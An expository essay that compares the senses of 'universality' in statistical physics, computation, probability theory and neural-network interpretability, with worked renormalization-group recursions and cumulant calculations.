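# What "universality" means in physics, mathematics, computation and neural network interpretability

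## One word for several claims

Universality is a technical term in physics, probability theory, computer science and, more recently, research on artificial neural networks. These fields share the word without sharing a definition. Each of the sentences below uses "universal" correctly by the standards of its own field:

- The critical exponents of the liquid–gas transition are universal: water and carbon dioxide have the same ones.
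- A universal Turing machine can run any program.
- Curve detectors look like a universal feature of image-recognition networks: AlexNet and VGG19, two networks of different design, both grow them.

At a fluid's critical point, the liquid and the vapour become indistinguishable. A critical exponent is the power that describes how fast some quantity, such as the density difference between them, vanishes or grows without limit as the fluid approaches that point. Levelt Sengers, Greer and Sengers (1976), in *Scaled equation of state parameters for gases in the critical region*, fitted measurements on six fluids, including carbon dioxide and steam, and found that the best-fitting exponents varied little from one fluid to another.

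A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Most Turing machines do one job. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the full table for one that can only add two whole numbers. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, described a single machine that can do the job of any other if the other machine's rules are written in code at the start of its tape.

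The sentence about curve detectors needs more explanation, because readers must first know what a neural network is and what people hope to find inside one.

### Neural networks, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. In the usual arrangement, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, data pass through layers of simple processing units, called neurons, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes on the total, often after replacing negative totals with zero. If a unit of this kind has weights 0.5 and −1 and receives 4 and 1, it puts out 1. If it receives 1 and 3, the total is −2.5, so it puts out 0. The number a unit puts out for a given input is its activation. After training, the weights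 stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A program first fills them in at random, a step that goes by the name of random initialization. Training then repeats a short cycle many times: run some examples through the network, score how badly it did, and nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the score. In symbols,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

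where θ is the full list of weights, L is the score (the "loss"), ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size.

Two networks with the same design and training data will therefore generally finish with different weights if they start from different random weights. The order of units within a layer is also arbitrary, because swapping two units, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. So there is no reason to expect unit 12 in one network to match unit 12 in another, and no guarantee that anything inside the two networks will match.

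In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network, and locate the difficulty in the complexity of what those numbers do together. Interpretability research tries to turn the numbers into an account that a person can follow and check. Mechanistic interpretability starts with the smallest parts and works upwards. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains that AI safety researchers care about this work because they would like to be able to establish that a model will never lie, an idea he calls highly speculative. Machine learning normally deals in average performance over a given range of cases, which cannot establish that a model will never do something.

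This research looks for features and circuits. A **feature** is a property of the input that a network represents internally, sometimes in a single unit and sometimes in a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. The distinction matters because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A **circuit** is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. In the same network, a car-detecting unit uses features from earlier layers to respond to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

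Curve detectors are units that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, and they come in families that together cover every angle. Olah and colleagues found them in the image networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which interpretability researchers now call the universality hypothesis, but described their evidence for it as anecdotal. If features recur, researchers who analyze networks by hand can use what they learn from months of work on one network to understand the next.

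### Convergence claims and capacity claims

The claims about fluids and curve detectors have the same shape, and the claim about Turing machines has a different one.

A **convergence claim** runs from many systems to one shared property. Let S be a set of systems and let P(s) be the property of interest in system s, for example the value of a critical exponent. The claim is then

∃v ∀s ∈ S: P(s) = v.

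In words, every system s in the set has the same value v. The claim is interesting only if the systems differ in other ways.

A **capacity claim** runs from one system, or one family of systems, to every target. Let T be a set of targets and F a family of systems. The claim is then

∀t ∈ T ∃f ∈ F: f reproduces t.

For every target, some member of the family reproduces it, either exactly or to within any margin of error fixed in advance.

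When a single machine does all the work, the statement needs one more part. Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *An Invitation to Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond*, write the condition on a universal Turing machine u in a form that comes to this:

∃u ∀t ∈ T ∃p ∀c: u(p, c) = t(c).

There is a machine u such that, for every machine t, some program p makes u give the same output as t on every input c. This is a capacity claim. Like a convergence claim, it begins with "there is one thing such that, for every…", but here p can be chosen to suit t. Every capacity claim includes something that can be adjusted to suit the target, such as a program, a set of weights or the strengths of some interactions. In a convergence claim, the property stays the same across different systems without any such adjustment.

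Either claim can be trivially true. The collection of all Turing machines reproduces every Turing machine because it contains them. Gonda and De les Coves call this collection the trivial simulator and develop a way to rank universal solutions by how economical they are, which places Turing's single universal machine strictly above it. A convergence claim is trivial when the members of the set are nearly identical, or when the property is so loose that every member must have it, as with the claim that all neural networks contain weights.

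The word applies to the Ising model from physics in both senses, so the model is a useful test of the distinction. A spin model consists of many small elements, called spins, and a formula that gives the energy of each arrangement of them. In the Ising model, each spin takes one of two values and interacts only with its neighbours on a grid. Physicists make a convergence claim when they place ordinary fluids, including water and carbon dioxide, in the universality class named after the three-dimensional Ising model with the same interaction strength everywhere.

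De las Cuevas and Cubitt (2014), in *Simple universal models capture all classical spin physics*, proved that the two-dimensional Ising model can simulate every other classical spin model if the strength of each interaction, and of the external field on each spin, can vary from place to place. With the right strengths, its low-energy states reproduce the target's energy levels, spin arrangements and thermodynamics, and the number of extra spins needed grows only polynomially. "Universal" here describes what this family of adjustable models can simulate, whereas a universality class groups systems by the large-scale behaviour they necessarily share. The family has no such fixed behaviour, since with the right settings it shows every phase of every spin model, including models in different classes. De las Cuevas and Cubitt describe this as, in some sense, an inversion of the averaging procedure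 physicists use to sort models into classes.

In *A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond*, Gonda, Reinhart and colleagues (2023) formalise one kind of universality, in which a single object is "all-encompassing" relative to a chosen set of targets. Their theory covers Turing machines and spin models, and they expect it to cover the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. It leaves out universality in statistical physics, but they suggest including it by treating the shared behaviour as a universal *explanation* that applies to many systems. This is a reasonable idea, but it replaces a claim about the systems with a claim about the reach of a theory. That a group of fluids have the same exponents is a claim about the fluids, and it could be measured before anyone had a theory to explain it.

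### Four questions

A claim of universality is hard to assess until four things about it are clear.

1. **Over which systems does it range?** The spread in practice is enormous. Turing's claim covers every machine of his kind, infinitely many of them. Levelt Sengers, Greer and Sengers tested six fluids and then relied on universality to predict the behaviour of nine more. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a 2026 conference paper on image networks, "universal" features are the ones that a *pair* of networks shares. A few hundred of them per pair were enough to recover 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both networks. This is a substantial result about two networks at a time, and the word "universal" on its own would not tell a reader that the number was two.

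2. **What exactly is the same?** Water and carbon dioxide share exponents, while their critical temperatures, pressures and densities all differ. A universal Turing machine matches its target's output and generally takes more steps to get there. For curve detectors the answer is less crisp. The weights are not the same, nor are the positions of the units, so the claim has to rest on some standard of "analogous", and different standards can give different verdicts.

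3. **What limit or mechanism produces it?** Near a critical point, as Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, explain, fluctuations spread over regions that contain very many particles, and the details of how any two particles interact cease to matter. The sameness belongs to that limit, and there is no reason to expect it in a glass of water at room temperature. Turing's result needs no such limit. It comes from an explicit construction, plus the assumption of an endless tape. The curve-detector claim began as an observation, with no derivation behind it.

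4. **What observation would refute it?** One unreachable target sinks a capacity claim. Gonda and De les Coves use this to show that no finite collection of spin systems can be universal: each member has a finite number of energy levels, so the collection has a largest number, and a spin system with more levels than that is out of reach. A convergence claim should fall just as easily, to one system in the set with a different value. In practice there is an escape, which is to decide afterwards that the awkward system was never in the set.

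Someone defending a universality claim can dismiss any exception as outside the set unless membership depends on something other than the result. Physicists can prevent this for systems with short-range forces, where theory assigns the class from the number of spatial dimensions and the number of components in the quantity that orders itself at the transition. Both are known before anyone measures an exponent. Image networks have no equivalent criterion yet. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every "non-trivial" vision model they examined carefully, but if a network without curve detectors turned up, someone would have to decide whether it counted as trivial. They also warn that two different features can be highly correlated, such as a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector. A test of the hypothesis must therefore distinguish a shared feature from a merely correlated one.

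The main technical senses of the word, with the kind of claim each one makes, are these:

| Sense | Kind of claim | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Universality class (statistical physics) | Convergence | Systems that differ in detail share the same critical exponents. |
| Central limit theorem | Convergence | Suitably rescaled sums of many independent random quantities with finite variance approach the same bell curve. |
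| Random-matrix universality | Convergence | Large random matrices share the same fine-scale eigenvalue statistics, largely regardless of how their entries are distributed. |
| Universality class (neural network theory) | Convergence | Networks that differ in design details share the same large-scale behaviour. |
| Turing universality | Capacity | One machine, suitably programmed, carries out any computation that any Turing machine can. |
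| Universal spin model | Capacity | One simple family of spin systems simulates every other. |
| Universal approximation | Capacity | Some member of a family of functions comes as close as desired to any continuous target on a bounded region. |
| Universality hypothesis (interpretability) | Convergence | Different networks learn analogous features and circuits. |

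## Universality classes in statistical physics

Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponents but different critical temperatures, 647 K and 304 K. In 1945 the physical chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the liquid and vapour densities of eight fluids against temperature, dividing each density and temperature by its value at that fluid's critical point. The data for all eight fluids fell on one curve. In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) treats this plot as the paradigm case of universality.

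The part of the curve that matters most is its tip, where liquid and vapour merge. Let t = (T − Tc)/Tc, the distance from the critical temperature Tc as a fraction of Tc, and let Δρ be the density of the liquid minus that of the vapour. Just below the critical point,

Δρ ∝ (−t)^β.

The exponent β describes how the gap closes, and Guggenheim's fit gave 1/3. The gap Δρ is an example of an **order parameter**, a quantity that is zero on one side of a continuous transition and grows from zero on the other. In a magnet the order parameter is the magnetization M, which shrinks as the magnet warms and vanishes at the magnet's critical temperature. In a uniaxial magnet, where each atomic spin points up or down along a single axis, M follows the same law as Δρ, with the same β, even though the molecules of a fluid move around and attract one another while the atoms of a magnet stay fixed in a crystal.

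In 1937 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had already proposed a theory with a single β for all systems. He wrote the free energy of a magnet (the quantity that a system at fixed temperature minimises) as F = V(RM² + UM⁴), where V is the volume, U is a positive constant and R is proportional to t. Odd powers of M are absent because up and down are equivalent without an outside field. Below the critical temperature the minimum lies at M² = −R/2U, so M ∝ (−t)^½ and β is 1/2 whatever the material. Landau's theory therefore made β universal but gave it the wrong value. The observed value is near 1/3, and the exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model gives 1/8.

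Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), traces the failure of Landau's theory to fluctuations. Near a critical point, a fluid contains drops inside bubbles inside drops, at every size up to a **correlation length** ξ, the distance over which the state of one region affects its surroundings. This length grows as |t|^−ν, where ν is another critical exponent, and becomes infinite at the critical point. Landau assumed that only fluctuations on the scale of atoms matter. His theory is correct only in more than four dimensions.

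### Kadanoff's hypothesis

In 1971 the American physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed that phase transitions fall into a small number of classes according to the dimension of the system and the symmetry of its ordered state, and that within a class "only the names of the variables are changed". Kadanoff (2010) says in *Theories of Matter* that he picked up the word "universality" from conversations with the Soviet physicists Sasha Polyakov and Sasha Migdal.

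For the cases here, symmetry is determined by the number of components in the order parameter. The Ising model has one component, because its spins point only up or down. Spins that can turn freely in a plane give two components (the XY model), and spins that can point anywhere in space give three (the Heisenberg model). A fluid belongs to the same class as the Ising model. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) describes how T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang related the two by dividing the fluid into cells and calling a cell "up" if it is denser than average and "down" if it is less dense. Neighbouring cells of similar density attract each other, just as neighbouring spins in a magnet tend to align.

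Kadanoff also said what it means for two systems to share a class. Take a magnet in which only nearest neighbours interact, and add an interaction between next-nearest neighbours. Let λ be the ratio of the new strength to the old one, and let m₀(t, h) be the magnetization at λ = 0 in an outside field h. According to the hypothesis, at any other λ

M = a · m₀(ct, bh),

where a, b and c are constants that depend on λ. Changing λ can move the critical temperature and stretch the axes of the graph, but it leaves the shape of the curve alone, and so it leaves the exponents alone. Batterman defines a universality class as the set of systems that changes of this kind connect.

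Universality here involves two ideas, stability under changes of microscopic detail and the claim that dimension and symmetry determine the class. Kadanoff's list of what λ might represent included a change from the Ising model to the Heisenberg model, which, as Batterman notes, changes the universality class.

### What better measurements changed

Batterman reprints some values of β that Kadanoff gave in 1971. Modern values come from two other exponents, ν and η, through the relation β = ν(1 + η)/2, which holds in three dimensions. The exponent η describes how fast correlations weaken with distance at the critical point.

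For the Ising class, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, found ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612 using the conformal bootstrap. This method works from consistency conditions that any theory of a critical point with the right symmetries must meet, without modeling a particular material. For the XY class, Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*, simulated spins on a grid and found 1/ν = 1.48872 and η = 0.03816. For the Heisenberg class, Chester, Landry and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping Heisenberg Magnets and their Cubic Instability*, found β = 0.369 with the bootstrap, and Hasenbusch (2020), in *Monte Carlo study of a generalized icosahedral model*, found the same value with simulations.

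| System | Components | β in 1971 | β now | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's theory | any | 1/2 | 1/2 | Mean-field |
| Ising model, two dimensions | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 (exact) | 2D Ising |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon | 1 | 0.35 | 0.3264 | 3D Ising |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 1 | 0.315 | 0.3264 | 3D Ising |
| Superfluid helium-4 | 2 | 0.359 | 0.3487 | 3D XY |
| Heisenberg magnet | 3 | not listed | 0.369 | 3D Heisenberg |

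Batterman concludes from the 1971 figures that the fluids, superfluid helium and the three-dimensional magnet all belong to one class, within experimental error, but this grouping is no longer accepted. Liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, below about 2 K. Its order parameter is a complex number, which has two components, so Kadanoff's hypothesis already places it in the XY class.

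Measurements of fluids and uniaxial magnets now agree, and *Conformal bootstrap* (2025), a history of the method, summarises them as ν = 0.63 ± 0.01. The best helium experiment, done in microgravity, gave ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001. Sorting by the old values of β would also have gone wrong because the 1971 figure for carbon dioxide and xenon is closer to helium's modern value than to their own.

Simulations and the bootstrap both put ν for the XY class at about 0.6717, roughly eight error bars from the helium measurement. Hasenbusch sees little room for doubt about the theoretical value and would like someone to reanalyse or repeat the experiment. Since two unrelated methods agree on that value, the experiment is a sensible place to look for the source of the discrepancy. The difference is about fifty times smaller than the gap between the Ising and XY values, so it gives no reason to move helium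 to another class in the table.

### The renormalization group, step by step

Kadanoff's hypothesis describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. The explanation came from the **renormalization group** (RG), which Kenneth Wilson developed in 1971 from an idea Kadanoff published in 1966.

An Ising model's coupling K is the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins divided by the temperature, so a large K means a cold system. One way to coarse-grain the model near its critical point is to divide the grid into blocks of three spins by three and replace each block with a single spin that points the way the majority did. The probability of each new arrangement is the sum of the probabilities of all the old arrangements that lead to it.

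The new spins are three times as far apart as the old ones, so the next step is to rescale, shrinking the picture by a factor ℓ = 3 to restore the original spacing. The correlation length, measured in grid spacings, is now ξ/ℓ.

The next step is to find how strongly the new spins interact. Even if only nearest neighbours interacted at the start, the blocked system will generally also have weaker interactions between more distant spins and among groups of four. In 1966 Kadanoff tracked only the temperature and the external field, but Wilson allowed for every possible coupling. A system is then a point in a space with one axis per coupling. Each round of blocking and rescaling moves the point, and repeated rounds trace a path called the RG flow.

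Some points, called **fixed points**, do not move. At a fixed point the correlation length ξ must satisfy ξ = ξ/ℓ, so it is either zero or infinite. Fixed points with ξ = 0 describe ordinary phases, such as a hot magnet with disordered spins, and those with infinite ξ describe critical points.

Close to a fixed point, the transformation is nearly linear. Suitable combinations of the couplings then change independently, each by its own constant factor. If s is the size of a small deviation along one of these combinations, then after one round

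s′ = ℓ^y s.

If y is positive, the deviation grows and is called **relevant**. If y is negative, it shrinks and is called **irrelevant**, and if y is zero it is called **marginal**. An ordinary critical point has two relevant deviations, one in temperature and one in field, and an experimenter has to tune both. For a fluid the second is in effect the pressure, which is why a fluid has a critical pressure as well as a critical temperature. Most differences between water and carbon dioxide either shrink under blocking or only shift the critical temperature and pressure. A universality class is the set of systems whose couplings, once tuned to criticality, flow to the same fixed point.

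The two growth rates determine all the exponents. One round changes t to ℓ^y t and ξ to ξ/ℓ, so a law of the form ξ ∝ |t|^−ν can hold only if ν = 1/y. If the field grows by a factor of ℓ^x per round in d dimensions, then β = (d − x)/y, and the susceptibility (the response of the magnetization to a weak field) diverges with exponent γ = (2x − d)/y (Wegner, 2016, *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff*). For the two-dimensional Ising model, y = 1 and x = 15/8, which gives β = 1/8 and γ = 7/4.

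Blocking also discards information, so it can't be reversed. Kadanoff concludes that it is practically impossible to work out a system's microscopic interactions from large-scale data. Two systems can have the same critical exponents and differ in almost every other way.

### A recursion worked by hand

Most models cannot be blocked exactly, but Migdal's approximation, which Kadanoff studied at length, can be written in one line. For the Ising model on a square grid with ℓ = 2, blocking keeps only the spins where every second row crosses every second column and removes the rest.

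The approximation comes first. Take the bonds along every other row and column and move them onto the parallel line next door. Each bond that remains on a surviving line now has strength 2K. Between two surviving spins s₁ and s₂ there is a single middle spin, with no other neighbours. Adding up the two states of the middle spin gives 2 cosh(2K(s₁ + s₂)). This equals 2 cosh 4K if s₁ and s₂ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between the survivors would make agreement more likely than disagreement by a factor of e^(2K′). Matching the two gives e^(2K′) = cosh 4K, or

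K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K.

Applying the rule repeatedly from K = 0.32 gives 0.331, 0.349, 0.381, 0.439, 0.546, 0.752 and so on towards infinity. This is a cold magnet, whose order looks more complete at each larger scale. Starting from 0.29 gives 0.280, 0.264, 0.239, 0.201, 0.146, 0.081 and so on towards zero, as expected for a hot magnet. The rule leaves K* = 0.305 unchanged. Its slope there is 2 tanh 4K* = 1.68, so a small deviation from K* grows by that factor each time the length scale doubles. Hence 2^y = 1.68, which gives y = 0.747 and ν = 1/y = 1.34.

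The exact values are K* = 0.441 and ν = 1. The shortcut puts the critical coupling 31 percent too low and the exponent 34 percent too high, and the method gives no advance estimate of the error because moving the bonds is not a small change. Still, the rule is a smooth function, and the phase transition appears only when the rule is repeated infinitely many times. This agrees with a general result in statistical mechanics that a finite system has no sharp transitions, because its free energy comes from a finite sum of smooth terms.

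With a single coupling, the rule can't show an irrelevant perturbation. For that, add a coupling L between diagonal neighbours, and this time remove every other spin in a checkerboard pattern, so that ℓ = √2. To lowest order in K, each removed spin leaves a coupling K² between every pair of its four neighbours. Ignoring the effect of L on the removed spins,

K′ = 2K² + L and L′ = K².

The fixed point is K = 1/3, L = 1/9. Near it, deviations in one direction grow by a factor of 1.72 per round, while those in another shrink to 0.39 of their size and change sign. The system reaches the fixed point from K = 0.392 if it starts with no diagonal coupling, and from K = 0.307 if L starts at half of K. These two magnets have different critical temperatures, but they have the same exponent because they reach the same fixed point. This is Kadanoff's λ test done on paper. The estimate of the exponent,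 ν = 0.64, is again poor.

### What a class does and does not fix

Members of a class differ in their critical temperatures, pressures and densities, and also in their amplitudes, the constants in front of the power laws. In Δρ = B(−t)^β, for example, B varies from fluid to fluid but β does not. Wegner notes that certain ratios of amplitudes are nevertheless the same throughout a class. One is the ratio between the correlation length's amplitudes just above and just below the critical temperature.

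Irrelevant perturbations fade gradually, and real samples are never exactly at the critical point. In the XY class, the slowest correction shrinks with the length scale L as L^−0.79, so a tenfold increase in scale reduces it only about sixfold. These corrections probably help explain why the early fluid measurements gave 0.35. Wegner recalls a 1970 conference report that described the scaling laws relating the exponents as being in "real trouble" in three dimensions, and he attributes these doubts partly to effects that nobody yet understood well.

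A system's universality class depends on the symmetry that emerges at large scale, which may differ from the symmetry of its atoms. In Hasenbusch's 2025 simulations, spins can point only in q evenly spaced directions in a plane, with q at least 12. At the XY fixed point, this restriction is a perturbation whose growth exponent y is about 0.89 for q = 3, −0.11 for q = 4 and −11.8 for q = 12. With 12 directions, the restriction fades so fast at large scale that the model has the same critical exponents as freely turning spins. With four directions, the restriction is also irrelevant close to the XY fixed point, but the model starts too far away to flow there. It is mathematically identical to two separate Ising models and has their critical exponents.

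Most real magnets are crystals, and a cubic crystal lattice slightly favours some directions of magnetization over others. Chester and colleagues proved numerically that this perturbation is relevant, so the Heisenberg fixed point is unstable in such a magnet. The perturbation grows very slowly, however, as the length scale raised to a power of only about 0.013. A weak perturbation doubles in strength when the length scale grows by a factor of roughly 10²³, and a centimetre of iron is fewer than 10⁸ atoms across. The exponent ν of the cubic class also differs from the Heisenberg value by only about 0.0003, far less than experiments can usually resolve. Many magnets that physicists assign to the Heisenberg class therefore strictly belong to another class, but this makes no practical difference.

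### Exponents that vary continuously

In 1971, the year of Kadanoff's hypothesis, the physicist Rodney Baxter solved the eight-vertex model, a two-dimensional model that violates it. The model is equivalent to two Ising models on a square grid, joined by a four-spin interaction of strength λ. At λ = 0 the two are independent. Changing λ, the kind of parameter that Kadanoff's test varies, changes the critical exponents continuously, even though the dimension and symmetry stay the same.

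This is because λ is marginal, meaning that its exponent y is zero. The exponent of any coupling is y = d − Δ, where Δ, the scaling dimension, measures how quickly fluctuations in the quantity the coupling multiplies die away with distance. In the Ising model, temperature multiplies the energy density. In two dimensions y = 1 for temperature, so the energy density has Δ = 2 − 1 = 1. The four-spin term is the product of the two Ising models' energy densities. Two independent models contribute 1 each, so the term has Δ = 2 and y = 2 − 2 = 0.

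To first order, λ therefore neither grows nor shrinks. In this model it stays marginal at higher orders too, which produces a continuous line of fixed points, each with its own exponents. Kadanoff and Wegner used this in 1971 to calculate how the exponents change for small λ. In three dimensions, the same sum gives Δ = 2 × 1.4126 = 2.825 and y = 0.175, so the coupling is relevant and drives the pair away from the decoupled fixed point instead of producing a line of fixed points.

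Baxter's model is a counterexample to the hypothesis as Kadanoff first worded it. Physicists have kept the hypothesis but added the condition that dimension and symmetry fix the exponents unless a marginal perturbation is present. This condition does not depend on Baxter's result, because the value y = 0, which makes the perturbation marginal, follows from exponents of the ordinary Ising model that were known before he solved his. The condition therefore differs from the escape described earlier, in which a defender dismisses every awkward case as outside the set.

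### Universality without a material

Renormalization also applies to systems that aren't made of atoms. One example is the rule x → rx(1 − x), applied over and over to a starting number between 0 and 1. For r between 1 and 3, the results settle on one value. Above r = 3 they alternate between two values, above 3.449 they cycle through four, above 3.544 through eight, and so on. In the 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that each interval between doublings is shorter than the last by a factor that approaches 4.669, and that the same factor appears for r sin(πx) and many other rules with one smooth hump. Applying the rule twice corresponds to blocking, and magnifying the result around the top of the hump corresponds to rescaling. The fixed point is a function with one relevant direction, and 4.669 is the factor by which deviations in that direction grow. The universality class depends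 on the shape of the hump at its top. If the top is flatter, falling away as the fourth power of the distance instead of the square, the factor is about 7.28. The central limit theorem can be understood in a similar way, with the bell curve as the fixed point, and theorists have also applied renormalization to neural networks.

### What does the renormalization group explain?

Philosophers of science agree that the RG is relevant to why different systems behave alike, but they disagree about its role. Batterman distinguishes between asking why a particular rainbow has its spacing, which may depend on the raindrops in that shower, and asking why all rainbows have the same spacing although raindrops differ. He argues that answering the first question for every rainbow would still not answer the second. The physicist Michael Fisher made a similar point about the critical exponent β. He argued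 that even if a computer solved the quantum mechanics of a material and produced the right exponent, nobody would yet understand why it depends on dimension and symmetry alone. For Batterman, an explanation of universality has to show why critical behaviour is stable when microscopic details change, and why the classes depend on dimension and symmetry. He holds that the RG does both.

According to Batterman, Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange think this makes the RG look more special than it is. They think the systems behave alike for an ordinary reason, which is that they share the same dimension and symmetry. Lange adds that the Ising model helps explain fluids because it accurately represents the features that matter, and he asks why anyone must also explain why those features are necessary. Batterman replies that someone has to show that these are the features that matter.

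The reply is a good one, because water and carbon dioxide share many features, and we need a theory to identify dimension and symmetry as the relevant ones. Lange could accept that and still say that the RG supplies the evidence for the explanation, while the shared features are the explanation itself. The remaining disagreement would then be about the word "explanation", and no measurement depends on it. Baxter's model is a problem for both sides. Eight-vertex systems with different λ have the same dimension and symmetry but different exponents, so citing those two features can't be enough. Batterman makes dependence on dimension and symmetry part of the concept of universality, but by his stability test, systems with different λ belong to different classes.

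Alexander Franklin, building on work by Paul Mainwood, argues that only the field-theoretic version of the RG explains universality, and that the blocking procedure does not. The field-theoretic version starts from a smooth order-parameter field and averages out the shortest waves first. Batterman replies that this version assumes what needs explaining, namely that the microscopic details don't matter. Its starting formula, an extension of Landau's free energy, already leaves out those details and contains only even powers of the order parameter. He therefore uses blocking, which starts from the microscopic interactions, to justify the formula.

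Batterman is right about the starting point, but he expects a lot from blocking. He concedes that choosing the couplings after each round is "to a certain extent an art", and says elsewhere that the choice of averaging scheme hardly matters. That may be true for an exact transformation, but the two approximate recursions above gave ν = 1.34 and ν = 0.64 for the same model. The precise values for three-dimensional systems come from other methods. For the Ising class, *Conformal bootstrap* lists ν as 0.6292 from the field-theoretic RG, 0.63002 from simulation and 0.62997097 from the bootstrap.

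None of these methods has proved that dimension and symmetry are enough to determine the critical exponents, even for the Ising class in three dimensions. The theory of that critical point has one relevant perturbation that respects the up–down symmetry and one that breaks it. *Conformal bootstrap* lists as an open problem whether it is the only such theory. If there were a second, two uniaxial magnets could have the same dimension, symmetry and number of relevant perturbations but different exponents. Experiments have found no such pair.

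## Limit theorems and random matrices

The central limit theorem in probability theory is a universality claim with a complete proof, and it explains why the bell curve appears in so many unrelated kinds of data.

Let X₁, X₂, … be independent random quantities that all follow the same distribution, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Add up the first n of them, subtract the mean of the total and divide by its standard deviation:

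Zₙ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ) / (σ√n).

As n grows, the probability that Zₙ is at most t approaches the area to the left of t under the standard Gaussian, or bell curve, e^(−u²/2)/√(2π). The limit is the same whether the X's are coin flips, waiting times or measurement errors, provided their variance is finite and not zero.

In *Universality for Mathematical and Physical Systems*, the mathematician Percy Deift notes that de Moivre and Laplace proved the central limit theorem for coin flips in the 18th century, and he treats it as the precedent for the newer results on random matrices described below. In the notation of convergence claims, S is the set of all distributions with finite variance, and the shared property is the limiting distribution of the standardized sum Zₙ. The theorem is also why very wide neural networks with random weights have nearly Gaussian outputs.

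The theorem on its own doesn't give the speed of convergence. For that we need cumulants, the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … in the expansion

ln E[e^(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + …,

where E means the average. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. For a quantity with variance 1, the third is the skewness, which measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero.

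When independent quantities add, so do their cumulants, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns products into sums. Multiplying a quantity by a constant a multiplies its k-th cumulant by a^k. Adding n copies and dividing by √n therefore gives

κ_k(Zₙ) = κ_k(Z₁) / n^(k/2 − 1).

The skewness of a sum of n independent, identically distributed variables falls as 1/√n, and its excess kurtosis falls as 1/n. The variables being summed can be very skewed, like the exponentially distributed waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, or symmetric, like the toss of a fair coin.

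| Quantity | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential variable | 2 | 6 |
| Standardised sum of 100 exponentials | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| One fair coin flip | 0 | −2 |
| Standardised sum of 100 coin flips | 0 | −0.02 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |

The remaining skewness affects the tails. The sum of 100 exponentials has a 2.8 percent chance of lying more than two standard deviations above its mean and a 1.7 percent chance of lying more than two below. For a Gaussian, the chance is 2.3 percent on each side.

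### The bell curve as a fixed point

We can get the same result by coarse-graining. We add two independent copies of a random quantity, which replaces two numbers with one (the blocking step), and then divide by √2 (the rescaling). Seven rounds combine 128 of the original quantities.

Each round multiplies the k-th cumulant by 2^(1 − k/2). In the renormalization group formula s′ = ℓ^y s, this means ℓ = 2 and y = 1 − k/2. The mean grows by a factor of 1.41 per round, so it is relevant. The variance stays the same, so it is marginal. The skewness is multiplied by 0.71 and the excess kurtosis by 0.5, so both are irrelevant, as are all higher cumulants. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* presents the theorem this way and concludes that only a distribution with variance σ² can flow to the Gaussian with variance σ². The irrelevant cumulants also determine the corrections at finite n,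 as *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) points out.

Subtracting the mean plays the same role as tuning the temperature of a fluid, but it is much easier because it requires only arithmetic. This helps explain why bell curves are common and critical points are rare. The variance is marginal, so there is a line of fixed points, one Gaussian for each σ², and dividing by σ removes the difference between them. Baxter's eight-vertex model also has a line of fixed points, but no change of units can remove the differences between those.

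Deift (2017), in *Some Open Problems in Random Matrix Theory*, describes another proof, which Lindeberg gave in 1922. Lindeberg replaced the X's in the sum with Gaussian variables of the same mean and variance, one at a time. Each term in Zₙ has a size of about 1/√n, so we can expand the effect of one swap in powers of 1/√n. The first- and second-order parts depend only on the mean and variance, which match, so only a third-order error of about n^(−3/2) remains. After n swaps the total error is at most about n^(−1/2), which vanishes as n grows. The sum of the X's therefore has the same limit as a sum of Gaussians, which is itself exactly Gaussian.

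### When the bell curve fails

Suppose a lamp stands one metre from a long straight wall and points at a random angle towards it. The position where the beam lands, measured from the nearest point of the wall, follows the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). About 0.64 percent of beams land more than 100 metres from that point. The average position over a million random angles has the same chance of being more than 100 metres away, because the average of any number of independent Cauchy variables has the same Cauchy distribution. *A central limit theorem for high risk* describes this distribution as a fixed point of the map that takes X and Y to (X + Y)/2. The central limit theorem doesn't apply because the Cauchy distribution has infinite variance.

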